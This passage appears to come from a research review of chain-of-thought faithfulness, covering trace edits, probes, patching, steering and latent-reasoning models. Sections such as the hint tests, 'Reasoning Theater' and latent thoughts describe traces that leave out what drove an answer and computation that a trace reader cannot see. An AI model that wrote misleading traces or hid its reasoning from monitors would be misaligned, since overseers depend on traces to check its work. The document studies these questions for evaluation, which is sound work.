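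Macar and colleagues found that models often ignored or quickly reversed the supplied sentences, which fitted poorly with the surrounding reasoning. An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that content doesn't matter. The models in Wang and Reid's second experiment had to answer immediately, so they couldn't write a correction, but the strange wording of the rewrites may still have affected how well the models used them.

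### Longer examples in the prompt

Wang and Reid designed their study partly in response to *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which reported that the length of the reasoning mattered more than its accuracy. Jin and colleagues lengthened the worked examples in a prompt and left the model to write its own trace for the new question. On GSM8K, longer examples raised GPT-3.5's score from 64.7% to 70.1% with handwritten examples, and from 65.8% to 78.8% with automatically generated ones. When they shortened the examples by merging steps, the model's score fell to roughly the level of a prompt with no examples.

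The added steps included rereading the question, summarising progress, writing an equation and checking the answer. They introduced no new facts but did demonstrate useful techniques, and Wang and Reid associate checking with the gains from longer traces. The reported scores are also those for the best number of steps on each dataset, which favours the longer prompts.

The evidence that wrong reasoning works just as well is weaker still. In one example, Joan has 10 books and Tom has 38. The altered version contains only one wrong step, 10 + 8 = 48, which the next line corrects to 10 + 38 = 48. A model could learn from this example to add the two numbers without learning anything false. On the coin-flip problems, where each step depends on the one before, Jin and colleagues say that a single error often broke the whole chain.

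### Training on traces from the wrong problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went much further by training models on traces that had nothing to do with the problem. The models had about 380 million parameters and learned from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first, ranking each by the distance already travelled plus an estimate of the distance left. Each line of a trace records a cell and these two numbers, so a program can check every step.

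Researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes with their correct traces and solutions. They trained another on the same mazes and solutions but shuffled the traces, so that each maze was paired with another maze's trace. On new mazes of the same type, the first model solved 79.9% and the second 83.3%. A model trained on solutions alone solved 10.0%. On a second type of maze, the scores were 56.2% with correct traces and 89.1% with shuffled ones. The models trained on shuffled traces never produced a valid trace for the maze they were given.

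Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes reached correct solutions with invalid traces. After further training that rewarded right answers, the accuracy of the model for the second maze type rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These results are strong evidence that a trace can help without describing a valid solution. Generic compute is a plausible explanation. Shuffled training doesn't teach a model to write anything specific to the maze, but its hidden states at those positions may still perform useful computation, as they did in the small model that learned to use filler dots. However, the shuffled traces did keep the correct format and some general information about mazes. Training on correct traces was also a harder task, because the model had to learn to imitate a long search as well as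 find the path.

When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the proportion of shuffled traces grew. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. A model that sees both shuffled and unshuffled traces may have trouble learning whether to rely on them.

In their models, longer traces also did not always indicate harder problems. The rank correlation between trace length and the number of steps A* needed was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on a different type of maze. Length followed difficulty only where training had taught the model how long a trace should be.

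These results are consistent with the finding that a wrong step lowers accuracy, because the experiments test different claims. Training on shuffled traces tests whether a model needs meaningful traces to learn a task, and the model learns not to rely on the content of its trace. Supplying a trace for a particular question tests whether a trained model uses that trace's content, and ordinary language models have learned from text in which earlier statements are usually relevant to later ones. Worked examples in a prompt are a third case, because the model copies their style but writes a new trace. A model could fail to benefit from shuffled traces in its prompt and still learn well from them in training.

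*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the text as a person reads it from the tokens as a store of information that one forward pass leaves for the next. The information a token stores for the model may differ from the token's meaning in English. Changing a word can't separate the two because it disturbs both, so a wrong answer after an edit doesn't show whether the English meaning or the stored information was responsible.

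### Inserted mistakes and paraphrases

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested the trace's influence by putting a mistake into one sentence and letting the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

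How often a mistake in the trace changed the answer depended heavily on the task. Averaged over where the mistake appeared, the rate was about half on AQuA's algebra problems but only about 7% on the easier of two sets of school science questions. A trace could also influence the answer without making it much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, mistakes changed the answer about 31% of the time, although writing a trace had raised accuracy by only 1 point.

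Lanham and colleagues also had another model paraphrase the beginning of the trace without access to the question. Accuracy barely changed, so they found no sign that the original wording carried hidden information that was useful for answering.

Reasoning models behave differently in both tests. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) altered the traces of nine reasoning models at five points, using only problems that all nine had solved. The changes included false facts, faulty steps, random characters and passages from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the right answer, particularly the larger ones and when the change came late. An unchanged answer is therefore no longer a sign that the model didn't use its trace, because it may have detected the mistake and corrected it.

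Recovering from an edit takes extra tokens, and some edits made traces more than 200% longer, so these comparisons don't hold length or compute fixed after the edit. Paraphrasing instead shortened traces and lowered accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues found that it removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which often come before a correction. A paraphrase can therefore preserve every mathematical statement and still remove the words that prompt a model to check its work.

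### Where the answer appears

A model that reads a trace may copy the answer from the last line. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this on GSM8K, whose solutions usually end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24." Errors in the final third of the solution lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first or middle third did not lower it. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept the rest, errors in the final third lowered accuracy by only 4 points instead of 76, so the larger drop does not show that the most important reasoning comes at the end.

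Garcia then combined correct and corrupted reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. The table shows how often the same model gave the right answer.

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The answer line had a much larger effect than the reasoning, but correct reasoning did make the model less likely to follow a wrong answer. In a test with no answer line, the model got 58% right from the steps alone, compared with 6% from the question alone. It could use the steps but usually followed a stated answer if there was one. It followed the stated answer about as often when it had written the reasoning itself, so unfamiliar wording is unlikely to be the reason.

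The position of the wrong answer also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter model followed it 59% of the time when it appeared at the end of the trace, but only 2% of the time when it appeared in a header before the question. The effect was weaker in larger models, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the wrong line in 1 of 100 cases.

Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginnings of traces because the final steps usually state the answer, which a model could copy. Their mistake test is more exposed to this problem. In the television example, the model's continuation ended by naming the wrong option, and the model may have copied its final answer from that sentence.

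Garcia's result is still evidence that content matters. Changing one number in the answer line barely changes the trace's length, so generic compute can't explain why the model's answer also changes. But the model may have copied the trace's conclusion rather than followed its reasoning.

As controls for such tests, Garcia recommends measuring accuracy with the question alone, recording where the answer appears in the trace, and introducing errors separately at the beginning, middle and end. An evaluator should also repeat the test without the answer line, and check whether the replacement text itself affects the answers. One of Garcia's placeholders, which ended with a promise to verify the calculation, led a small Phi model to put a minus sign in front of 58 of its 100 answers.

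## How can the written trace be compared with the model's internal states?

DeepSeek-R1 was asked to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. It wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all the options three times. Before it wrote anything, a probe on its hidden states had already predicted its final choice with over 90% confidence, and that confidence didn't change as the text grew. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls such text performative because the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding.

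### Three readings at one point in a trace

To find such cases, Boppana and colleagues stopped at many points in each trace and took three readings at every point:

- **Probe.** It reads the hidden states so far and gives a probability for each of the options A to D. Its training target is the option the model will finally choose, even if that option is wrong.
- **Forced early answer.** As in budget forcing, the software ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. The model's probabilities for the four letters are the reading.
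- **Text-only reader.** Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees the text so far and judges which option the model is heading for. It must not solve the question itself, and it replies "N/A" if the text gives no sign.

A prediction by the probe or the reader is correct if it matches the model's final choice. Suppose that a fifth of the way through a set of traces, the probe is correct 85% of the time and the reader 40%. The 45-point gap measures how much information about the answer is in the hidden states but not yet in the text. If both start at 40% and rise together, that information appears in the text about as soon as it appears in the hidden states.

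Several things besides concealment can widen the gap. Before the model writes anything, the reader has no text to work from, so there will be a gap on any question the model can answer directly. The reader was also instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so some of its lag comes from caution. A correct forced answer shows that the model can answer at that point, but not that it had already worked out the answer, because it may finish the computation during the forward passes that produce the forced answer.

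Boppana and colleagues therefore also compared how quickly the probe and the reader became more accurate over the length of the trace. They fitted a curve to each method's accuracy and averaged the difference between the two slopes. A value near 0 means that both improve at about the same rate.

### Easy questions and hard ones

The study used two large reasoning models with public weights, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The easier questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

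| Model | Questions | Probe and reader: difference in slope | Forced answer and reader: difference in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the reader reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance for R1 and improved together, which Boppana and colleagues take as a sign of genuine reasoning. The contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose value on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its value on MMLU.

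Part of this contrast could be due to probe error. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where R1's best probe matched the final choice 68% of the time, compared with 88% on MMLU. A less accurate probe will outperform the reader by less, whatever the model is doing. However, forced answers need no training and show the same pattern.

How difficult a task is also depends on the model. In smaller models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, a probe could generally decode the final answer to an MMLU question only later in the trace. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that a trace is most informative when the model can't do the task without writing. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace. The researchers suggest that these answers may have relied too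 heavily on whatever the model was working through at that moment. A wrong forced answer is therefore weak evidence that the model hadn't settled on an answer.

### Backtracking and early stopping

In another example, R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same point.

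Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark each step at which R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish. These traces had 2.0 marked steps per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other traces. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6 respectively.

The abstract says that such steps appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The counts show only that the steps are about twice as common when the probe is less confident. A "wait" in the text is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but far from proof.

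It is even less clear whether the model's internal answer changes before the model writes about the change, or changes because of what the model has written. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as in stretches without one. That wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond, the results for GPT-OSS were mixed, and changing the length of the window altered the trends.

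The software can also stop generation early when the probe is confident. According to the abstract, this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. In the detailed results for R1, it saves 68% on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 97% of the original accuracy on both. The 50% saving is consistent with the finding of genuine reasoning on hard questions, because a model can need the first half of a trace and very little of the second.

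### Early answers in eleven languages

A forced early answer can be right simply because the trace already states the answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, checked for this. They gave models the same school mathematics problems in 11 languages, cut each trace at every tenth of its length and forced an answer. They then combined two quantities in one score:

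score = ∫₀¹ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr

Here a(r) is the share of problems the model gets right after seeing a fraction r of its trace, and g(r) is the share of those right answers that already appear in the text. If the model gets 60% of problems right after seeing 30% of the trace, and a quarter of those answers already appear in the text, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili. On translated problems from the AIME competition, it scored 0.06 in English and 0.00 in Swahili. The score can't be high when the model is rarely right. On AIME, the model could rarely answer from a partial trace, as we would expect if it needed the written steps.

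Nemotron-32B, which comes from the same base model but had different reasoning training, scored only 0.11 on the school problems in English. It was right more often than the distilled model when the trace was cut early, but it tended to write the correct answer in the first fifth of its trace and then keep going. Once the answer is in the text, this test can't distinguish a model that is only copying it from one that has also worked it out internally. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model relied on its text.

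The model might also have remembered the answers from training. Liu and colleagues took the problems that a model had solved with no trace, changed one number in each and tested the model again. In English, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer in 32% of cases without a trace and 20% with one. About a tenth of the edited problems happened to keep the same answer, so these figures overstate memorisation. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recompute. But the test only counts how often a model repeats the old answer, so a model that gave a new wrong answer would pass. Their paraphrase test is more convincing, because the model still solved 81% of the reworded problems without a trace.

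### Signals that an answer is right

Hidden states can also help predict whether an answer is correct. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another model mark the intermediate answer in each passage as right or wrong. They trained a probe to predict this mark from the passage's last hidden state.

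The probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, the AUC was 0.84 on the MATH competition problems and 0.67 on logic problems. On MATH, some of the signal was present before the model wrote the intermediate answer. A probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a passage and 79% accurate at its best. However, about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the best probe.

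The practical test is stronger evidence. When the software stopped the model at the first answer the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right, the model used 24% fewer tokens than with full traces and scored 88.2%, compared with 88.6%. At a similar token count, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers scored about 82.5%, while a probe-guided version scored 87.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has information about correctness that it doesn't use. The probe had an advantage, though, because it was trained to recognize right answers from the hidden states using up to 1,000 problems with marked answers.

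A method from Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, needs no marked answers. It measures how far the hidden states move from one token to the next:

StALT = average over tokens t of Σₗ w(t, l) · ‖h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)‖

In this formula, h(t, l) is the hidden state at token t and layer l. The weights w sum to 1 across the layers and are largest where the state changes most from one layer to the next. In reasoning models, the formula's value was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, especially in mathematics and science.

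Token count separated right from wrong answers about as well as StALT did, because the models tended to write less when they were right. For Qwen3-4B, the AUC on MATH-500 was 0.69 for StALT and 0.71 for token count, while on GPQA-Diamond it was 0.70 for StALT and 0.66 for token count. StALT still separated right from wrong answers among traces of similar length, so it measures more than length. It also rose when the researchers switched on the model's thinking mode, and fell among both right and wrong answers when the prompt supplied worked solutions. These changes link StALT to how much the model has to work out for itself, but Furuya and Tanimura don't claim to have isolated a cause, and StALT doesn't show what the states contain.

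### What a probe cannot show

Probes have two weaknesses as evidence about reasoning. The information a probe finds may have no influence on the model's answer, as with the filler dots. The probe may also compute a result itself instead of reading it from the hidden states. In the apple problem from the first section, the hidden states contain the numbers 23, 20 and 6, and a powerful enough probe could learn to subtract and add them.

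A control task measures the risk that a probe learns a rule itself instead of detecting it in the model's internal states. The experimenter invents a rule that the model has no reason to represent, such as a fixed but arbitrary letter for each word in the vocabulary, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe learns the arbitrary rule as well as the real one, its success is better evidence of the probe's capacity to learn than of what the model represents.

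Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on random labels, and it scored 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This control is weaker than it seems, because random labels teach a probe nothing it can apply to new questions, so even a probe capable of solving MMLU questions would have failed. Their results by layer are better evidence that the probe wasn't solving the questions itself. R1's lower layers also contain the question, yet probes there did poorly, and accuracy rose sharply from about layer 20. Results for just the questions the model gets wrong would also help, because a probe that solved the questions itself would tend to predict the right answer instead of the model's.

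Accuracy also depends on the type of probe. On MMLU, a simple probe that read a single token's state was only 32% accurate, while one that combined states from the whole trace so far reached 88%. The second probe may combine information that the model itself hasn't yet combined.

Testing the probe on another type of problem shows whether it has learned something general. The MATH probe from Zhang and colleagues had an AUC of 0.83 on GSM8K, as high as a probe trained on GSM8K, but a GSM8K probe had an AUC of only 0.56 on logic problems. A probe trained on logic problems ranked AIME answers well, with an AUC of 0.81, but its confidence estimates were off by an average of 31 percentage points. Software that used those estimates to stop a model at a fixed confidence level would stop it at the wrong times.

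### Changing the states

None of these checks shows that the model uses what a probe finds. For that, the experimenter has to change the hidden states and see what happens to the answer.

Ablation removes a piece of information or switches off the component that carries it. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to combine given numbers into a target number and to check its attempts (*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*). Switching off as few as three attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens, could stop the model from checking its answers. Unlike reading correctness with a probe, this shows that the model needed those heads. Lee and colleagues describe them as one necessary component of what may be a larger mechanism.

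Ablation can also disrupt parts of the output unrelated to reasoning. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Suppressing the most active features in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model consistently disrupted its mathematical notation and the box around its final answer. A grader that relies on the box would record lower accuracy even if the calculation were intact.

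The remedy is a sham intervention, in which the experimenter changes the hidden states at the same positions and layers by the same amount, but in a random direction or with values from an unrelated question. If ablation lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% and the sham lowers it to 72%, only 12 of the 20 percentage points lost are specific to the information removed.

Activation patching replaces a state instead of removing it. Suppose the model has to answer the apple problem directly, and a second version starts with 33 apples, so that the answer is 19 instead of 9. The experiment has three steps:

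1. Run the model on the version with 33 apples and save the hidden state at one layer and token position.
2. Run it on the version with 23 apples and record its probabilities for 9 and 19.
3. Run the 23-apple version again, overwrite the state at the same layer and position with the saved one, and let the model compute the rest.

If 19 becomes much more likely, that position carried information about the quantity and the model used it. Repeating the experiment across layers and positions shows where the information travels. Brauer and colleagues applied the same idea to filler dots by transplanting stored entries between questions.

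Replacing every state at a low layer is effectively the same as running the model on the other question, so patching too many states at once proves little. Patching too few can miss a real effect, because the model may have a copy of the information elsewhere or recompute it from the prompt. The mixture of old and new states may also be unlike anything the model normally processes, which is another reason to compare the patch with a sham patch.

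### Five tests for a state that carries the reasoning

Wang combines these methods into a protocol for deciding whether an internal state is a mediator, a state that carries part of the process leading from the question to the answer. The experimenter must first find the same candidate state using different search methods, random seeds and stretches of the trace. The state must then pass five tests.

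| Test | Procedure | Result needed to pass | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence | Read the state before the decisive written step | It is already predictive | The state isn't only a late echo of the text |
| Necessity | Ablate the state | Performance falls more than with matched shams | The model uses the state |
| Sufficiency | Copy the state from a correct attempt into an incorrect one | This rescues more answers than a random patch | The state carries information that can correct the answer |
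| Specificity | Compare the effect with that of the strongest sham | The real intervention has a clearly larger effect | The effect isn't a general disturbance or a switch into a "thinking mode" |
| Text against state | Corrupt the text but preserve the state, then do the reverse | Corrupting the text does less damage | The answer depends more on the state than on the wording |

A precedence test alone is easy to pass. If the experimenter is predicting whether the model will answer correctly, a state that only reflects the question's difficulty will be predictive from the start. A state can also be necessary without being sufficient, because the model may need it to answer correctly even if the state can't correct a wrong answer without other information.

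Only the last test directly compares the written content (S) with the internal path (Z). In the apple problem, the experimenter could change 23 − 20 = 3 to 23 − 20 = 5 and copy in the relevant hidden state from the unaltered run. The reverse condition keeps the correct sentence and ablates the state. Wang reports that corrupting the text did less damage than ablating the state on ordinary word problems, but more on tasks that made the model depend on a written plan.

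Damage to the written text and damage to the internal state have no common scale. One wrong digit may be a mild change to the text and a full ablation a severe change to the state, or the other way round. Wang's protocol has no rule for making the two equally severe. A fairer comparison would vary the strength of both changes and report how the result depends on it.

### Steering a model into reasoning

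Experimenters can also add to a hidden state. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for features whose activity differed between prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning and prompts asking for a direct answer. They tested these features one at a time, kept those that improved accuracy, and strengthened them in runs with the direct prompt. They intervened only as the model produced its first token.

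The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of tokens written in brackets.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with steering | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

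For the smaller Llama model, steering recovered 89% of the gain from the step-by-step prompt with about a third as many tokens. The experiment shows that a small internal change can replace the instruction to reason. It doesn't show that the model can reason without a written trace, because the steered model still wrote about five times as much as it did when answering directly. The improvement may come from the text, the extra computation or the hidden states. Steering the model and then forcing an immediate answer would test whether the internal change helps without the writing.

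Suppressing the features lowered performance even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which He and colleagues take as evidence that the features have a causal role in reasoning. They also report controls showing that the features aren't tied to particular wording or length.

The effect didn't extend to every task. On GPQA-Diamond, steering changed the six models' accuracy by between −9.1 and +3.0 points. Step-by-step prompts lowered accuracy for all six, but the set-up may be partly responsible. Three of the models wrote about 500 tokens on average with very little variation, which suggests that a length limit cut off many answers.

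### Hints that the trace leaves out

In a hint test, the evaluator asks a question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option C. If the hint makes the model switch to C, the evaluator checks whether the trace mentions the hint. Wang's review of this work suggests that reasoning models mention influential hints more often than other models, but still far from always.

A trace can be incomplete without being unfaithful, that is, without misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. Many researchers treat an unmentioned hint as a sign of unfaithfulness, but "Chain-of-thought can be faithful without hint verbalization" (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) disputes this. Suppose the hint leads the model to check option C first, and the calculation it then writes settles the answer. The trace leaves out why the model started with C but correctly shows the steps that determined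 the answer. If the written calculation has no effect on the answer, the trace is misleading whether or not it mentions the hint. A hint test should therefore also edit the written steps to see whether the answer depends on them.

### Working without access to internal states

Probes, ablation, patching and steering require access to hidden states, which providers of commercial models rarely give. Without this access, an evaluator can still use forced early answers and a text-only reader if they can see the full trace and write the beginning of the model's answer. Liu and colleagues measured their main score this way. These methods can show that a model can answer before its text reveals the answer, but they can't identify which internal state is responsible.

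Some providers don't let evaluators begin the model's answer. They can instead paste part of a trace into a new prompt and ask for an immediate answer, but the model may treat the text as someone else's work, and it may reason again before answering, even if told not to. Singh, Le and colleagues, in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B not to reason, and it still wrote about 575 reasoning tokens on average, compared with about 24 for the ordinary version.

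When the provider hides the trace or shows only a summary, the evaluator can still change the question and vary the reasoning budget. Changing the numbers in a question tests for memorised answers, and adding hints tests for outside influences. A right answer at the lowest budget suggests that the model needed little writing, provided the reported token count is reliable. The evaluator could also run the internal tests on a similar model with public weights, but the results may not carry over. R1 and GPT-OSS differed on GPQA-Diamond, and two models built on the same Qwen base differed in the multilingual study. Alternatively, the provider could run a probe and a set of sham interventions on questions the evaluator chooses, and publish the raw results.

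## What changes when a model computes more between one token and the next?

Most language models run through their layers once for each token they write, so every token takes the same amount of compute. Some newer designs run some of their layers several times before writing a token, or pass hidden states forward without writing anything. Two outputs with the same number of tokens can then take different amounts of compute, and the model can do longer calculations that don't appear in the text.

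### Running the same layers again

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped model, passes its hidden states through a block of layers, then passes the result through the same block again. After the last loop, it predicts the next token in the usual way. The extra loops add computation but no weights, because every loop uses the same ones.

Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs 30 of them four times for each token. It then makes 30 + 30 × 4 = 150 layer passes per token instead of 60. If all layers take the same amount of compute, each token takes 2.5 times as much as it would without looping. An evaluator who gives this model and an ordinary 60-layer model 100 tokens each is therefore giving the looped model as much compute as the ordinary model uses for 250 tokens.

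The looped model should get 40 tokens at 150 layers each to match the arithmetic of the ordinary model, which gets 100 tokens at 60 layers each. This also makes the longest chain of serial steps equal, at 6,000 layers. But the looped model's chain passes through text only 40 times, compared with 100 for the ordinary model, so a reader of its trace sees fewer intermediate results for the same amount of computation.

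Looping usually makes the user wait longer too, but not always. In *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), every loop after the first takes in the previous loop's hidden state from the preceding token. Loops for neighbouring tokens can then run at the same time, so several loops take little longer than one. Elapsed time is therefore not a reliable measure of the extra arithmetic either.

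### Passing hidden states forward as thoughts

Coconut, a method that Meta researchers published in 2024, carries a result from the last layer back to the first without turning it into a token:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens the thinking phase.
2. It feeds the last layer's hidden state directly into the first layer as its next input. This is one latent thought.
3. It repeats this a preset number of times, often six.
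4. The software inserts a marker that closes the thinking phase, and the model writes its answer in words.

Coconut starts with a model that reasons in writing and trains it in stages, replacing more of the written steps with latent thoughts at each stage until no written steps are left. CODI, a later method, trains a written and a latent version together and pushes their hidden states to match at one key token. PCCoT revises a set of latent thoughts together over several iterations instead of producing them one by one.

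*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) introduced a fourth method, FLaRe. It refines random noise over several steps into eight lists of numbers that act as a compressed reasoning trace. The same model then takes these lists as input and generates the answer. The table shows how much compute each method uses per GSM8K question with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

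| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written | Extra passes before the answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 30.3% | 3.2 | 0 | 40 ms |
| Written trace | 59.3% | 27.6 | 24 | 267 ms |
| Coconut, 6 thoughts | 36.0% | 3.2 | 6 | 104 ms |
| CODI, 6 thoughts | 55.6% | 6.2 | 6 | 136 ms |
| PCCoT, 3 iterations | 54.1% | 1.2 | 3 | 69 ms |
| FLaRe, 1 step | 56.7% | 2.2 | 2 | 47 ms |
| FLaRe, 20 steps | 59.1% | 2.2 | 40 | 461 ms |

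Coconut writes as many tokens as the direct answer but takes 2.6 times as long. FLaRe writes 2.2 tokens whether it uses one refinement step or twenty, but twenty steps take almost ten times as long as one.

Counting passes helps but doesn't fully measure compute, because each FLaRe pass updates all eight lists at once. Forty passes therefore make 320 updates, compared with about 28 tokens for the written trace. With 20 steps, FLaRe appears to use about one-twelfth as much compute as the written trace if we count tokens, but about twelve times as much if we estimate operations. A compute record for such models needs separate entries for latent passes and for the number of positions each pass updates.

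### Does more latent compute raise accuracy?

Ouali and colleagues varied only the latent budget of trained models at inference. Coconut's accuracy stayed roughly flat from 0 to 12 thoughts. CODI's accuracy fell by about a point when its budget rose from 6 thoughts to 12. PCCoT's fell from 54.1% at 3 iterations to 42.8% at 12. A depth-recurrent model that they trained themselves was as accurate with 6 loops as with 64.

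PCCoT was trained with exactly three iterations, so by the twelfth it was working on hidden states unlike any from its training. Its drop in performance therefore doesn't show that extra computation is harmful in general. The depth-recurrent model is better evidence of what extra computation does, because it was trained with 2 to 16 loops and its accuracy levelled off well within that range. Even so, this is one small model on school mathematics, and such problems may need only six loops.

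FLaRe's results show why an evaluator might look at more than the final answer. Increasing the number of steps from 1 to 20 raised the model's own accuracy only from 56.7% to 59.1%. But the same increase raised the accuracy of written traces, which a separate 3-billion-parameter decoder translated from the model's latent thoughts, from 36.6% to 62.6%. The decoder never saw the question, so the additional steps must have improved the thoughts, even though the model could already answer nearly as well from the rougher ones.

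Coconut does gain from more thoughts when it is based on GPT-2, a much smaller model. In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that this version's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 21.0% with four thoughts to 27.1% with six. In their test on logic problems, the last few thoughts corrected some wrong answers but overturned some right ones, with little net gain.

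The proposed remedy is to vary the number of latent steps. A small added network reads the hidden states, predicts how much progress remains, and sets the number of remaining steps for each question. The abstract reports accuracy gains of up to 7.2 percentage points and up to 29.0% fewer latent steps, but these results come from different models. The 7.2-point gain was on MultiArith, which has 180 problems, so it amounts to 13 more correct answers. That model used 11.0% fewer steps. The model that used 29.0% fewer steps gained between 0.5 and 3.5 points. On GSM8K, no model gained more than 2.3 points, and one gained nothing.

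With the same budget of four latent steps, the GPT-2 version of CODI scored 36.6% on GSM8K when every question got the same number of steps and 41.5% when the number could vary. The gain came from how the model distributed its latent compute across questions, so reporting only the average number of steps would hide it.

In LoopCoder-v2, Yang and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with one, two, three and four loops, each on the same 18 trillion tokens of text and code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, the models scored 43.0%, 64.4%, 27.6% and 22.4% respectively.

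The researchers attribute the peak at two loops to their parallel design. Taking the previous loop's state from the neighbouring token introduces a mismatch, which stays about the same size with each loop while the benefit of looping shrinks. A design without that mismatch might peak later. The two-loop model also did about twice as much arithmetic on every training token as the one-loop model, so the jump between them isn't purely an effect of inference compute. But more training compute alone can't explain the pattern, because the three- and four-loop models received even more and did worse.

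### Do latent thoughts influence the answer?

A latent reasoning model can score higher than a direct-answer model without using its thoughts. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tests whether a model uses them by ending the latent thinking phase early and forcing it to answer. In one problem, Baldur draws 5 pails of water each morning and 6 each afternoon, and each pail holds 5 litres, so he draws 55 litres a day. The model answered 85 with no thoughts or one, 55 with two, 165 with three, and 55 with four or more.

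Versions of GPT-2 trained with Coconut and CODI each used six latent thoughts. On arithmetic, they typically settled on their final answer after a little over half to about two-thirds of those thoughts, while a model with a written trace needed nearly all of its steps. On two sets of logic problems, the latent models usually gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six.

One of those sets, ProsQA, gives a long list of facts about which categories are kinds of others, then asks which of two categories something belongs to. Coconut scored 98.0% on it, and a model trained to answer directly scored 76.0%. If removing the thoughts rarely changes Coconut's answers, most of that 22-point gain can't come from computation at inference. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the training may be responsible or that the tasks may be too easy. The training is the more likely explanation on ProsQA,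 because the direct-answer model got about a quarter of the questions wrong. A benchmark should therefore test a latent model with its thoughts removed, as well as a separate model trained without them.

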